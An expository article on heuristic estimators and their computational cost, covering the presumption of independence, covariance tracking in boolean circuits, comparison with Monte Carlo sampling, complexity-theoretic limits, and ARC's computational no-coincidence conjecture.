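# The computational cost of evaluating heuristic estimators

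## What is a heuristic estimator, and how is its cost measured?

A heuristic estimator is a proposed kind of algorithm for estimating the value of a mathematical quantity. It takes an exact definition of the quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a single number as its best guess. The algorithm reaches this guess by deduction, as in a proof, but the guess isn't guaranteed to be correct, and a further argument can change it.

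Most work on heuristic estimators comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep advanced AI systems from acting against human interests. ARC wants to know how a neural network will behave on untested inputs, and it expects ordinary proofs about such systems to be infeasible. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes this research as combining mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network works inside, with formal verification, the practice of proving that a program meets its specification. Researchers have working heuristic estimators for a few narrow classes of problem, but no general-purpose one exists yet. Whether a general one could run with a reasonable amount of computation is an open question.

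### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians can often estimate a number well long before anyone can prove the estimate. One example is the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, up to some large number N. By the prime number theorem, a random integer x up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The same is true of x+2, but the probability that both are prime is extremely hard to calculate.

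Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, handle this with a default guess. When nothing is known about how two events relate, they multiply the probabilities, as one would for two separate coin flips. That gives a probability of 1/ln²N for each x, and so about N/ln²N twin primes up to N. More generally, the presumption of independence is to estimate E[XY], the average of a product, as E[X]E[Y] until someone gives a reason to think that X and Y are related. The paper credits the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the rule earlier in much the same form.

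Such an estimate can be wrong in two ways. The first is chance. Near 10,000, a random pair (x, x+2) has about a 1 in 100 probability of being a twin prime, so we expect about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four, which is a little unusual but doesn't cast doubt on the reasoning.

The estimate can also be wrong in a more serious way, by missing a relation between the two events. Applied to pairs (x, x+1), the same steps again give N/ln²N prime pairs, and therefore infinitely many as N grows. But one of any two consecutive integers is even, and 2 is the only even prime, so the only such pair is (2, 3). Nothing in the original calculation indicated this, because its probabilities account for bad luck but not for relations that nobody has noticed. Parity also changes the twin prime estimate, but in the opposite direction. If x is a prime above 2, then x+2 is odd, which doubles its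 chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate to roughly 1.32 × N/ln²N.

Some relations are much harder to spot than evenness. The equation a³ + b³ = c³ has no solutions in positive whole numbers, but the presumption of independence predicts infinitely many, thinly spread, with about three among the numbers up to a million. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and further analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Without small solutions there can be no large ones, so the estimated probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0. Christiano and his co-authors regard the identity as much easier to find than a proof of Fermat's last theorem, but still very far from trivial.

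### From checking proofs to weighing arguments

A heuristic estimator is naturally modeled on a proof verifier, a program that reads a formal statement and a purported proof and checks the proof line by line. The verifier has three possible outputs: the proof establishes the statement, the proof refutes it, or the proof is invalid, which leaves the statement undecided. A heuristic estimator reads a quantity Y and a set of arguments, usually written π, and always outputs a number, written G(Y | π), even if the set is empty. A verifier needs only one proof to settle a question, but a single heuristic argument is not conclusive, so the estimator must accept several. If Alice has a reason to think that Y is large and Bob has a reason to think that it is small, the estimator must combine both reasons.

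Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, use a toy problem to show how a heuristic estimator revises its estimates. The problem is to estimate the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in the square roots of the twenty whole numbers from 101 to 120. Before any of the roots has been calculated, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so the first estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. If an argument then proves that the digit for √101 is 5, the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A second argument proves that the digit for √102 is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After all twenty arguments, the estimate equals the exact sum, 78.

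The first of those arguments was a valid proof, but it moved the estimate from 90 to 90.5, away from the true value of 78. No estimator can avoid this entirely, because some true facts are unrepresentative, and someone looking for misleading ones would usually find some. ARC therefore asks that estimates be consistent with each other, but not that every argument improve the estimate. For example, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates.

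An estimator has to be given arguments, just as a proof verifier has to be given proofs, and its output is only as sophisticated as its input. The total cost therefore has two parts. The evaluation cost is the time the estimator takes to evaluate a given argument, and the search cost is the computation needed to find a good enough argument. In mathematics the two can be very different. For example, anyone can confirm the identity about cubes by multiplying out brackets, but coming up with it is harder.

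### A circuit with three random bits

A small boolean circuit shows what an argument contributes. A boolean circuit is a fixed sequence of logical operations, called gates, on inputs that are each 0 or 1. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be three such inputs, set by fair coin flips, and let the circuit compute

(x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃).

We call the first inner gate A and the second B. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so its output is the product of its inputs. We want to know how often the whole circuit outputs 1.

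The simplest estimator applies the presumption of independence at every gate. Gate A outputs 1 with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, and so does gate B. Both figures are exact because the coin flips are independent. The estimator then multiplies these two probabilities and estimates that the circuit outputs 1 with probability ¼ × ¼ = 1/16. This last step is wrong because gates A and B share the input x₂, so when one outputs 1, the other is more likely to output 1 too. The circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three bits are 1, so the true probability is 1/8, twice the estimate.

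The missing piece is the covariance of A and B, the standard measure of how far two quantities move together. By definition Cov(A, B) = E[AB] − E[A]E[B], and so

E[AB] = E[A]E[B] + Cov(A, B).

Here the covariance is 1/16, and the corrected estimate is 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8.

So far this may look like cheating, since the covariance seems to be the answer in disguise. But an estimator can work it out gate by gate, without going through the eight possible inputs. Christiano and colleagues use the following rule for the covariance of a product UV with some third quantity W:

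Cov(UV, W) = E[U] Cov(V, W) + E[V] Cov(U, W).

The rule is generally an approximation, though it is exact for jointly Gaussian variables and introduces no error in this circuit. A fair bit has variance ¼, and variance is the covariance of a quantity with itself, so Cov(x₂, x₂) = ¼. Gate A is the product x₁x₂, so the rule gives Cov(A, x₂) = ½ × ¼ + ½ × 0 = 1/8. Gate B is the product x₂x₃, and applying the rule again gives Cov(A, B) = ½ × 1/8 + ½ × 0 = 1/16.

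In the version of this method that takes arguments, an argument is a list of pairs whose covariance the estimator should track. The list contains no probabilities and no answer, and the estimator treats every pair not on it as unrelated. For the three-bit circuit, a sufficient list has three entries: x₂ with itself, A with x₂, and A with B. Each covariance is computed from the one before it, so without the middle entry the covariance of A and B comes out as 0 and the estimate falls back to 1/16.

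The same oversight can also make an estimate too high. The 2022 paper gives an example circuit whose last gate is an XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Both inputs come from AND gates that share an input bit. Assuming independence at every gate gives an estimate of 30/64 for the probability that the circuit outputs 1. The true probability is 2/8, because the shared bit makes the AND gates tend to agree.

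Tracking every pair of nodes would make the argument unnecessary, but it is practical only for small circuits. The three-bit circuit has six nodes, counting inputs and gates, and so 21 pairs, counting each node with itself. The number of pairs grows as the square of the number of nodes, so a circuit with a million nodes has a million averages and about 500 billion covariances to track. With a list of pairs to track, the work grows only with the size of the circuit plus the length of the list.

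Considering pairs is also not always enough. For example, any two of the three values formed by two random bits and their XOR are independent, but together they determine the third. A million nodes form more than 10¹⁷ groups of three, and the total number of groups of all sizes is 2 to the power of one million. Only a short list could make it feasible to account for relations among large groups, but with some lists the method produces "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

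### Counting steps, and the price of sampling

Computer scientists measure the computational cost of an algorithm by its running time, the number of elementary steps it takes as a function of the input size n. They usually care about the rate of growth and drop constant factors, so an algorithm that takes 3n² steps and one that takes 50n² both run in time O(n²), read "order n squared". For neural networks, the usual step is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers.

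In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) count cost this way for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). These are basic neural networks that alternate between multiplying by a table of weights and applying a simple function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. In a network of width n, each table has n² weights. One of their test networks has width 256 and four hidden layers, so it has five tables of 65,536 weights each. Running it once takes about 330,000 multiplications and nearly as many additions, or about 0.65 million FLOPs.

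Accuracy is usually measured by the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared difference between the estimate and the true value. A tolerance, written ε, sets how low this error should be. A smaller ε requires a more accurate estimate, which normally takes longer to compute, so an estimator's running time depends on both n and ε.

The standard for comparison is sampling, also known as Monte Carlo estimation: run the function on N random inputs and average the outputs. Its cost follows from a short calculation. Let f be the function, μ its true average output and σ² the variance of its output, that is, the average of (f(x) − μ)² over random inputs x. The error of the sample average is

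[(f(x₁) − μ) + (f(x₂) − μ) + … + (f(x_N) − μ)] / N.

Square this and take the average over all the ways in which the inputs might have been drawn. Each of the N squared terms averages σ². Each cross term, such as (f(x₁) − μ)(f(x₂) − μ), averages zero, because the inputs are independent and overshoots cancel undershoots. What remains is

mean squared error = Nσ² / N² = σ² / N.

Reducing this to ε²σ² takes N = 1/ε² runs, so the total cost is 1/ε² times the cost of running f once. For an MLP of width n with a fixed number of layers, the total is O(n²/ε²), the baseline that Wu and colleagues set out to beat.

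Sampling takes 100 runs when ε = 0.1, 10,000 when ε = 0.01, and a million when ε = 0.001. Dividing ε by ten multiplies the number of runs by a hundred. On the width-256 network, 10,000 runs take about 6.5 billion FLOPs, which is very little for a modern computer.

Matching sampling is harder than it may seem, because the number of runs needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of possible inputs or the complexity of the function. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits, for which a simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0.5 for the average output when the true value is about 0.49. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference. The output is 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is about 0.5, and the average of 10,000 runs is typically off by 0.5/100 = 0.005, half the difference. An estimator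 that works by deduction has to derive this difference from the structure of the circuit in the same time, while sampling requires no understanding of why the average is 0.49.

Sampling does badly with rare events. If the circuit outputs 1 with a tiny probability p, then fewer than about 1/p runs will most likely produce only zeros. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ runs, more than any computer could perform. Christiano and colleagues point out that for many circuits, a heuristic argument can distinguish the two in exponentially less time. For example, if an argument establishes that the output is 1 only when 256 seemingly unrelated fair bits are all 1, the estimator multiplies 256 factors of 1/2.

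A fair comparison between estimators therefore plots mean squared error against FLOPs. For sampling, doubling the FLOPs always halves the mean squared error. Another method beats sampling at a given number of FLOPs if its mean squared error is lower.

### Average case, worst case and rates of growth

The mean in "mean squared error" is taken over different things for sampling and for most heuristic estimators. For sampling, the average is over the random draws, and the mean squared error is σ²/N for every function with finite variance. Most heuristic estimators are deterministic. They make the same error every time they are given the same circuit and argument, so their error can only be averaged over the choice of circuit.

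An average-case guarantee bounds the average error over instances drawn from some distribution, while a worst-case guarantee bounds the error on every instance. An estimator that is exactly right on 999 circuits out of 1,000 and off by 0.5 on the last one has a mean squared error of 0.25/1,000 = 0.00025, the same as sampling a fair yes-or-no output 1,000 times. Its worst-case error is 0.5, which for a probability is about as bad as a blind guess. Whether that matters depends on where the circuits come from. If they are random, the bad one turns up about once in a thousand times. If a person or an optimisation process picks them, it could turn up every time. Wu and colleagues prove an average-case result. Their algorithm reads the weights of one network and estimates that network's average output, and the squared error is averaged over networks with random weights.

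Running time is polynomial in the problem size n if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It is exponential if adding one to n multiplies the running time by a constant factor, as when an algorithm tries all 2ⁿ settings of n input bits.

| n | n² | n³ | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 900 | 27,000 | about 1.1 billion |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

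At a billion steps per second, the n³ algorithm takes a thousandth of a second when n = 100, while the 2ⁿ algorithm takes about 40 trillion years.

Complexity theorists conventionally call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, but that is a loose standard compared with sampling. Suppose one run of a circuit with a million gates takes a million steps, so 10,000 samples take 10 billion steps. An estimator that tracked the covariance of every pair of gates would run in polynomial time, but it would have to compute 500 billion covariances, which would take at least fifty times as many steps as the sampling.

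## Why is it not enough that a heuristic estimator exists?

It is easy to write an estimator that is exact for every boolean circuit. The program runs the circuit on all 2ⁿ settings of its n input bits and returns the fraction for which the output is 1. It needs no heuristic arguments, but it is too slow to use on all but the smallest circuits. With n = 100, there are already about 1.3 × 10³⁰ inputs to run.

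Another trivial estimator is extremely fast. It accepts an argument that consists of a single number, and it returns that number. Every quantity then has a short argument that leads to a perfect estimate, namely its true value written out. All the work has moved to whoever supplies the argument, and a wrong number is just as acceptable to the estimator as the right one. (ARC's later conjecture about matching the cost of sampling includes a condition meant to exclude such arguments.)

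This is why efficiency has been part of the problem from the beginning. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues defined a heuristic estimator as "an efficient program", and Alignment Research Center's 2024 *Research update* also specifies that it should be "computationally efficient". The 2022 definition comes with a test. Each convincing informal argument, such as the one about twin primes, should have a formal version that, once given to the estimator, keeps the estimate near the expected value regardless of what arguments are added later. The number-copying program fails this test because two people can supply different numbers. A programmer could still pass any finite list of test problems by writing the expected answers into the estimator, so Christiano and his co-authors planned to keep a private set of problems for testing proposals.

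### Six claims and what each leaves open

The statement that heuristic estimation "works" could mean any of several things, and evidence for one of them can leave the others wide open.

| Claim | What would establish it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An estimator with the desired properties exists | A definition of the algorithm and a proof that it has the properties | Its running time, and whether any argument leads it to an accurate estimate |
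| It runs in polynomial time | A proof that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input | The size of that power, the constant factors, and the length of the arguments it needs |
| It runs within a practical budget | Operation counts on circuits or networks of the relevant size, compared with sampling | Its cost at larger sizes, and the cost of finding its arguments |
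| A short argument exists for each quantity | A proof that some string of limited length leads the estimator to an accurate estimate | How to find that string, and how to recognise it |
| The argument can be found | A search algorithm with a bound on its running time | Whether anyone else can check the result without repeating the search |
| The argument can be checked | A fast program that accepts good arguments and rejects bad ones | Whether good arguments exist, and how to find them |

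A polynomial running time doesn't guarantee that an estimator is fast unless the length of the argument is limited, because the argument is part of the input. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) mentions the extreme case of supplying a separate argument for every possible input of a circuit. The list of arguments is then exponentially long, so an estimator that runs in polynomial time relative to the list can still take exponential time relative to the circuit.

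Finding an argument can also be much harder than checking it. In an interactive proof system, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. Christiano and his co-authors note that some of these systems let the verifier efficiently confirm any statement that has an exponentially long proof, but the prover has to do an exponential amount of computation. Neyman thinks finding heuristic arguments is, in general, as hard as finding proofs.

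Checking a heuristic argument also takes more than checking a proof, because an argument with no errors can still omit a crucial fact. For the three-bit circuit of the previous section, an empty list of covariances contains no mistakes, but it leads to an estimate of half the true value, and the output doesn't show that anything is missing.

### The coherence properties

Without a definition of a good argument, one can still ask whether an estimator's outputs fit together. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that an estimator should have:

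- Constant expectations: the estimate of a constant c is c.
- Linearity: the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Respect for proofs: anyone with a proof that X ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X from being negative, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Independence of irrelevant arguments: an argument that has no bearing on X does not change the estimate of X.
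- Invariance to repetition and rearrangement: repeating the arguments or changing their order makes no difference.
- Presumption of independence: the estimator multiplies its estimates of X and Y to estimate XY, unless an argument gives a reason to think that they are related.

The properties about irrelevant arguments and about independence are informal, since nobody has precisely defined when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think that two quantities are related. Christiano and his co-authors knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they did not claim that having all six would make an estimator reasonable. But for fixed numbers defined by a finite computation, brute-force calculation satisfies all six, because the exact value of a product is the product of the exact values. For such numbers, the only difficulty is making the estimator efficient.

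Monotonic improvement, the property that no argument makes an estimate worse, is deliberately left off the list. The listed properties sometimes force an estimate in the wrong direction, as in the square-root example. There, respect for proofs sets the estimate of the first digit to 5, and the estimates of the other nineteen digits stay the same because the proof is irrelevant to them. Linearity then raises the estimated total from 90 to 90.5, away from the true sum.

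Some of the properties are easy to satisfy separately. An estimator that returns the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds on a quantity respects proofs, but it isn't linear. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator returns ½ for each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, although the products provably add up to 1. The presumption of independence would give ¼ for each product.

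### How hard is the exact answer?

The acceptance probability of a circuit is the fraction of inputs on which it outputs 1, so calculating it exactly means counting those inputs. Complexity theorists use the name #P (read "sharp P") for the class of problems that ask how many solutions a fast program would accept. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in this class. Counting the accepted inputs of a circuit is #P-hard. It remains so for a very simple kind of circuit, the 3CNF formula, such as

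(x₁ OR x₂ OR x₃) AND ((NOT x₁) OR x₄ OR x₅).

A 3CNF formula joins any number of clauses with AND, and each clause joins three literals with OR. A literal is a variable or its negation.

Even deciding whether a circuit's acceptance probability is zero is hard. If it isn't zero, a single accepted input proves it, and anyone can check that input by running the circuit once. Nobody knows a comparably short certificate that works for every circuit that rejects all its inputs. This decision problem is coNP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems for which every "no" answer has a short, quickly checkable certificate. If every circuit that rejects all its inputs had a short proof that it does, coNP would equal NP, the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has such a certificate. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ.

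Good relative accuracy is therefore also hard to achieve. An estimate that is always within a factor of two of the true probability is 0 exactly when that probability is 0, so computing it is at least as hard as deciding whether the probability is 0.

A small additive error is much easier to achieve, since random sampling achieves it for every circuit. Even the randomness is unnecessary if some problems solvable in exponential time need circuits of exponential size, which is a standard assumption. It implies that there are efficient pseudorandom generators, which are deterministic programs that stretch a short seed into a long string that small circuits can barely distinguish from a random one. The seed has only a constant times log n bits, so there are polynomially many seeds. For example, there are n³ seeds of 3 log₂ n bits, or a million when n = 100. Running the circuit on the string from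 each seed and averaging the outputs gives a deterministic estimate with small additive error in polynomial time.

Pseudorandom sampling would still not be the kind of estimator that ARC is looking for. Neyman classes it as inductive, along with ordinary sampling, because it observes outputs and extrapolates from them. His example is a circuit that reads three whole numbers a, b and c and accepts if the larger of a and b equals the larger of b and c. This happens when b is the largest of the three, with probability about 1/3, and also in the much rarer case that a = c. An average over pseudorandom inputs would come out near 1/3 without separating the two cases. A deductive argument can cover the first case alone, and the estimator can then account for those acceptances and leave the rest unexplained. Christiano and his co-authors think the difference between measuring a probability and deriving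 it is important, but they could not define it precisely.

### Two properties in polynomial time, but not three

In a chapter presenting joint work at ARC, Neyman proves that an efficient estimator for the acceptance probabilities of boolean circuits can satisfy both linearity and respect for proofs. Linearity here means that the estimate for a circuit equals the average of the estimates for that circuit with some input bit fixed at 0 and with that bit fixed at 1. Respect for proofs means that the estimates satisfy every proven linear inequality, for example that one circuit accepts at most as often as another.

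The algorithm first checks which of its arguments are valid proofs of such inequalities, and lists what they prove. It adds the equations that must hold between versions of the same circuit with different input bits fixed. It then uses linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, to find a set of estimates that satisfies the entire list. Finally, it builds a simple linear model of how the circuit behaves on individual inputs, chosen to agree with these estimates, and averages the model over all inputs of the circuit being estimated. Every step takes time polynomial in the combined length of the circuit and the arguments. The theorem doesn't state the degree of the polynomial, so it gives no practical bound on the running time.

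With good arguments, the algorithm can produce informative estimates. A random clause of three literals is true with probability 7/8, so the average acceptance probability is (7/8)ᵏ across all k-clause 3CNF formulas that have the same variables in the same places but differ in which are negated. For the two-clause formula above, this default is 49/64. Neyman refines it with one correction for each variable, based on where that variable is negated. Because x₁ appears plain in one clause and negated in the other, it always makes exactly one of them true. The other clause is then true if either of its two remaining literals is true, which has probability 3/4, so the correction for x₁ lowers the estimate to 48/64. The other variables appear only once and don't change the estimate, so the final value is 48/64, which is the exact acceptance probability.

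In a test on ten thousand random formulas, each with ten variables and five clauses, this method explained 78% of the variance in acceptance probability. If the arguments include proofs of the averages involved, the polynomial-time algorithm reproduces the same estimates.

Given poor arguments, the algorithm produces arbitrary estimates. With no arguments, the linear model is empty and the algorithm returns 0 for every circuit, even those that always output 1. More generally, many sets of estimates may satisfy the proven inequalities, and the algorithm uses whichever one the linear programming method finds.

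A program can efficiently approximate the centre of the region of permitted estimates, but using the centre as the estimate violates the independence of irrelevant arguments. For three circuits about which nothing has been proved, this method gives an estimate of ½ each, as one would hope. Adding a fourth circuit that outputs 1 when all three of the others do, along with the inequalities that relate it to them, raises each of the three estimates to 14/25. The estimates rise because higher probabilities for the three circuits allow a wider range of probabilities for the fourth, which moves the centre upwards. But the inequalities hold for any three circuits, so they contain no information about these particular ones and should not change their estimates.

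It also seems reasonable to require every estimated probability to lie between 0 and 1, which Neyman calls 0-1 boundedness. He proves that no polynomial-time estimator can combine this property with linearity and respect for proofs unless P = PP. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, and PP includes questions such as whether a circuit accepts more than half of its inputs. If P equaled PP, a computer could also count a circuit's accepted inputs exactly in polynomial time, which hardly any complexity theorist expects.

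The proof turns a hypothetical estimator with all three properties into a program that counts exactly. Take a 3CNF formula with k clauses, and add input bits that determine which literals are negated. Call the enlarged circuit D. The estimator receives 8k + 1 arguments about it:

- One argument proves that D accepts exactly (7/8)ᵏ of its inputs.
- For each clause and each of its eight patterns of negation, another argument proves that D outputs 0 whenever all three literals of that clause are false.

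Respect for proofs makes the estimate 0 for each group of inputs on which a given clause fails in a given way. By linearity, this 0 is the average of the estimates for the inputs in the group. None can be negative, so all must be 0. Every input that D rejects belongs to at least one such group, so its estimate is 0. Every input that D accepts has an estimate of at most 1. But the average over all inputs must be (7/8)ᵏ, the true fraction of accepted inputs. This requires the estimate to be exactly 1 for every accepted input.

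The estimator is now correct on every input of D. Fixing the negation bits turns D into a particular 3CNF formula, and linearity makes the estimate for that formula exact. Multiplying this estimate by 2ⁿ gives the number of inputs that satisfy the formula, which is #P-hard to compute. For a formula with a thousand clauses, 8,001 simple arguments would be enough to find this number.

Brute-force enumeration has all three properties, so an estimator with all three exists, but there is almost certainly no efficient one. Clipping estimates to between 0 and 1 would not help, because the clipped values would no longer average correctly and linearity would fail. The theorem assumes that the properties hold exactly and for all circuits, so it does not rule out an efficient estimator that violates one of them slightly or only in unusual cases.

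### Estimating one's own estimates

None of these properties says which estimate to choose when the proofs permit several. The 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues tries to narrow the choice with the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If someone could foresee that the next argument would raise an estimate on average, they should raise it already. In the example of the twenty square roots, the estimate of the digit sum is 90.5 after the first argument. The estimate of what the estimate will be after the second argument should then also be 90.5. Written out for any set of arguments Π and any smaller set Π′ contained in it, this property, called iterated estimation, is

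G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The inner G(Y | Π) is a quantity defined by a program that runs the estimator on Y with the arguments in Π. The outer estimator must therefore accept expressions that contain its own code. It can't just run the inner program. In the example, running it would give 90, the estimate after both arguments, but the outer estimator has received only the first argument and should return 90.5. It has to use only the arguments it has been given to estimate the result of a calculation that it could carry out.

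Using a heuristic estimator to estimate its own output can take many steps. Suppose an estimator takes n² steps for a computation of length n. Its run is then a computation of length n², so estimating the result of that run would take about n⁴ steps, and another level of nesting would take about n⁸. The running time remains polynomial for any fixed number of levels, but the exponent doubles with each one.

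The estimator could avoid the computation by recognising expressions of the form G(Y | Π), ignoring the extra arguments, and returning G(Y | Π′). This special rule would satisfy iterated estimation but defeat its purpose, because it wouldn't make any other estimate more sensible. It isn't clear whether such a rule is compatible with linearity and respect for proofs. Neyman also leaves open whether an efficient estimator can satisfy iterated estimation in a meaningful way. Even if one can, the property would be of little help in designing it, because the simplest equation it provides already contains the code of the estimator we are trying to find.

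The 2024 paper therefore tries replacing the outer estimator with an average over a known distribution of problems. An estimator f is called accurate with respect to a predictor X if the average of (Y − f(Y))X is zero. If the average isn't zero, adding a suitable multiple of X to f would reduce f's mean squared error. Under this definition, no estimator has to examine its own code, but combining several arguments requires additional computation. The standard way to combine predictors is linear regression, which requires knowing how strongly they are correlated with each other.

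The paper tests this on the average product of n Gaussian variables with mean zero. A formula from 1918 gives the exact answer as a sum with one term for every way of dividing the variables into pairs. Four variables have three such pairings, while a hundred have about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸. An argument can specify a large set of pairings whose terms are easy to sum. For example, if the hundred variables are divided into 25 groups of four and pairs are allowed only within a group, there are 3²⁵ terms, about 847 billion, but their sum factors into a product of 25 sums of three terms each.

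Suppose that two arguments pick out two such sets. Each partial sum is quick to compute, but regression requires counting the pairings that the two sets share, which Christiano and his co-authors prove is #P-hard. Their proof converts a 3CNF formula into two sets of pairings whose overlap equals the number of inputs that satisfy the formula. Two arguments can thus be quick to evaluate separately but extremely slow to combine. The theorem applies only to weighted sums of the two estimates, but they conjecture that no other exactly accurate combination is efficient either.

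Approximate accuracy is sometimes computationally feasible. An algorithm in the same paper estimates the overlaps by drawing random pairings. The number of samples grows as 1/(ε²σ⁴), where ε is the tolerance and σ measures how far the predictors are from being redundant. Halving σ multiplies the number of samples by sixteen. If two exponentially large sets differ by a single pairing, σ is exponentially small and the algorithm takes exponential time.

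A second test, on the permanent of a matrix, raises doubts about accuracy even when estimates are quick to compute. To calculate a permanent, one chooses an entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies them, and adds up the products for all possible choices. For a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that calculating permanents is #P-hard, even if all entries are 0 or 1. The presumption of independence gives quick estimates. If one treats the choices in different rows as independent, the estimate is the product of the row averages times the number of possible choices, or 1.5 × 3.5 × 2 = 10.5. The same method with columns gives 12.

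Regression can combine the row estimate, the column estimate and a similar one for the whole matrix into an estimator that is accurate with respect to all three. But the combined estimate is negative for some matrices with only positive entries, whose permanents must be positive. The paper also describes a more natural estimator that combines the three by multiplication. It avoids this fault but is not accurate in the required sense. After these two tests, ARC abandoned accuracy as a formalization of its principle and left open what the right one would be.

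### Short certificates that nobody knows how to find

The results so far mostly concern how much computation it takes to evaluate arguments. Random 3CNF formulas are a well-studied case in which good arguments exist and are quick to check, but nobody knows how to find them efficiently.

Suppose someone draws m clauses at random over n variables. Any particular assignment satisfies all the clauses with probability (7/8)ᵐ, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ. With 100 variables and 600 clauses, that is about 0.00002, so almost every such formula is unsatisfiable. But this calculation doesn't prove that a given formula is unsatisfiable, because it would give the same result for the rare formulas that do have a solution.

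Feige, Kim and Ofek proved in 2006 that almost every random 3CNF formula with enough clauses has a short proof, checkable in polynomial time, that no assignment satisfies it. Their theorem also covers formulas with too few clauses for any known polynomial-time method to prove them unsatisfiable.

The first part of the witness, which is easy to compute, shows that any satisfying assignment would have to make an odd number of literals true in nearly every clause. The second part is a large collection of small groups of clauses in which these parity conditions contradict each other. For instance, if every variable occurs an even number of times in a group, adding the group's conditions modulo 2 cancels all the variables and can leave the false equation 0 = 1. Any assignment must therefore violate the parity condition of at least one clause in each group. With enough groups, there are more violations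 than the first part allows, so no satisfying assignment exists.

Checking a group takes only some addition, but the proof that the groups exist is probabilistic and does not show where in the formula they are. An estimator given the collection as its argument could establish in polynomial time that the acceptance probability is 0, but no known method is guaranteed to find the collection in polynomial time.

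## Does every surprising fact about a circuit have a short argument that is quick to check?

ARC suspects that short, checkable arguments exist for far more than random 3CNF formulas. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians are often confident of statements that nobody has proved. For example, most mathematicians believe that all ten digits appear equally often in the decimal expansion of π, though nobody knows whether they do. Gowers explains this confidence by the principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there would have to be a reason, and the first million digits show no sign of one.

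The reason for a surprising fact can be a heuristic explanation rather than a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians call this pattern Chebyshev's bias. They can explain it heuristically, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

Gowers's principle also differs from ordinary induction. If 3s had made up 11% of the first million digits, we would expect by induction to see about the same share in later digits. Under Gowers's principle, there would be a reason for the excess, which might or might not imply that it continues.

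*A computational no-coincidence principle*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in February 2025, restates the principle as a precise conjecture about circuits. ARC's wider research depends partly on this conjecture, which it formulated in 2023. A trained neural network predicts its training data far better than a random network does, and ARC wants to explain such facts from the network's internal structure. If the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might lose faith that neural networks can be explained in this way and change direction.

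### The conjecture

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone. For example, the Toffoli gate flips its third bit if its first two are both 1, and applying it twice restores the original bits. A reversible circuit has as many output bits as input bits and never sends two inputs to the same output, so it rearranges the possible strings of bits.

A reversible circuit C on 3n bits has the property P(C) if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. For n = 1, the four inputs 000, 010, 100 and 110 must all produce outputs that end in 1. A circuit that flips every bit has the property for every n.

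The computational no-coincidence conjecture says that there is a polynomial-time program V, the verifier, which reads a circuit C and an argument π and either accepts or rejects, such that:

- for every circuit with the property P(C), there is an argument of length polynomial in the size of C that makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no argument makes V accept.

ARC thinks the conjecture probably holds even if the argument's length must be quasi-linear, meaning proportional to the size of the circuit apart from logarithmic factors.

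Unlike a proof verifier, V may accept some circuits that lack the property. ARC gives an example in which it has to. Suppose a circuit ignores its first n bits, passing them through unchanged, and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible structure. There are 2ⁿ ways to set the middle n bits when the last n are zeros, and each leads to an output ending in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The probability that none does is

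(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2ⁿ) ≈ 1/e,

or about 37%. Some of these circuits therefore have the property by luck, and the untouched bits are the only structure that an argument could point to. V has to accept those circuits, so it presumably has to accept the unlucky ones as well. This does no harm to the conjecture because a random circuit almost never leaves a third of its bits alone.

### How surprising is the property?

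To see how unlikely P(C) is, treat the circuit as a completely random rearrangement of the strings of 3n bits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. The output for each of them ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and these events are nearly independent. The probability that none of them happens is therefore about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2⁻ⁿ × 2²ⁿ) = e^(−2ⁿ).

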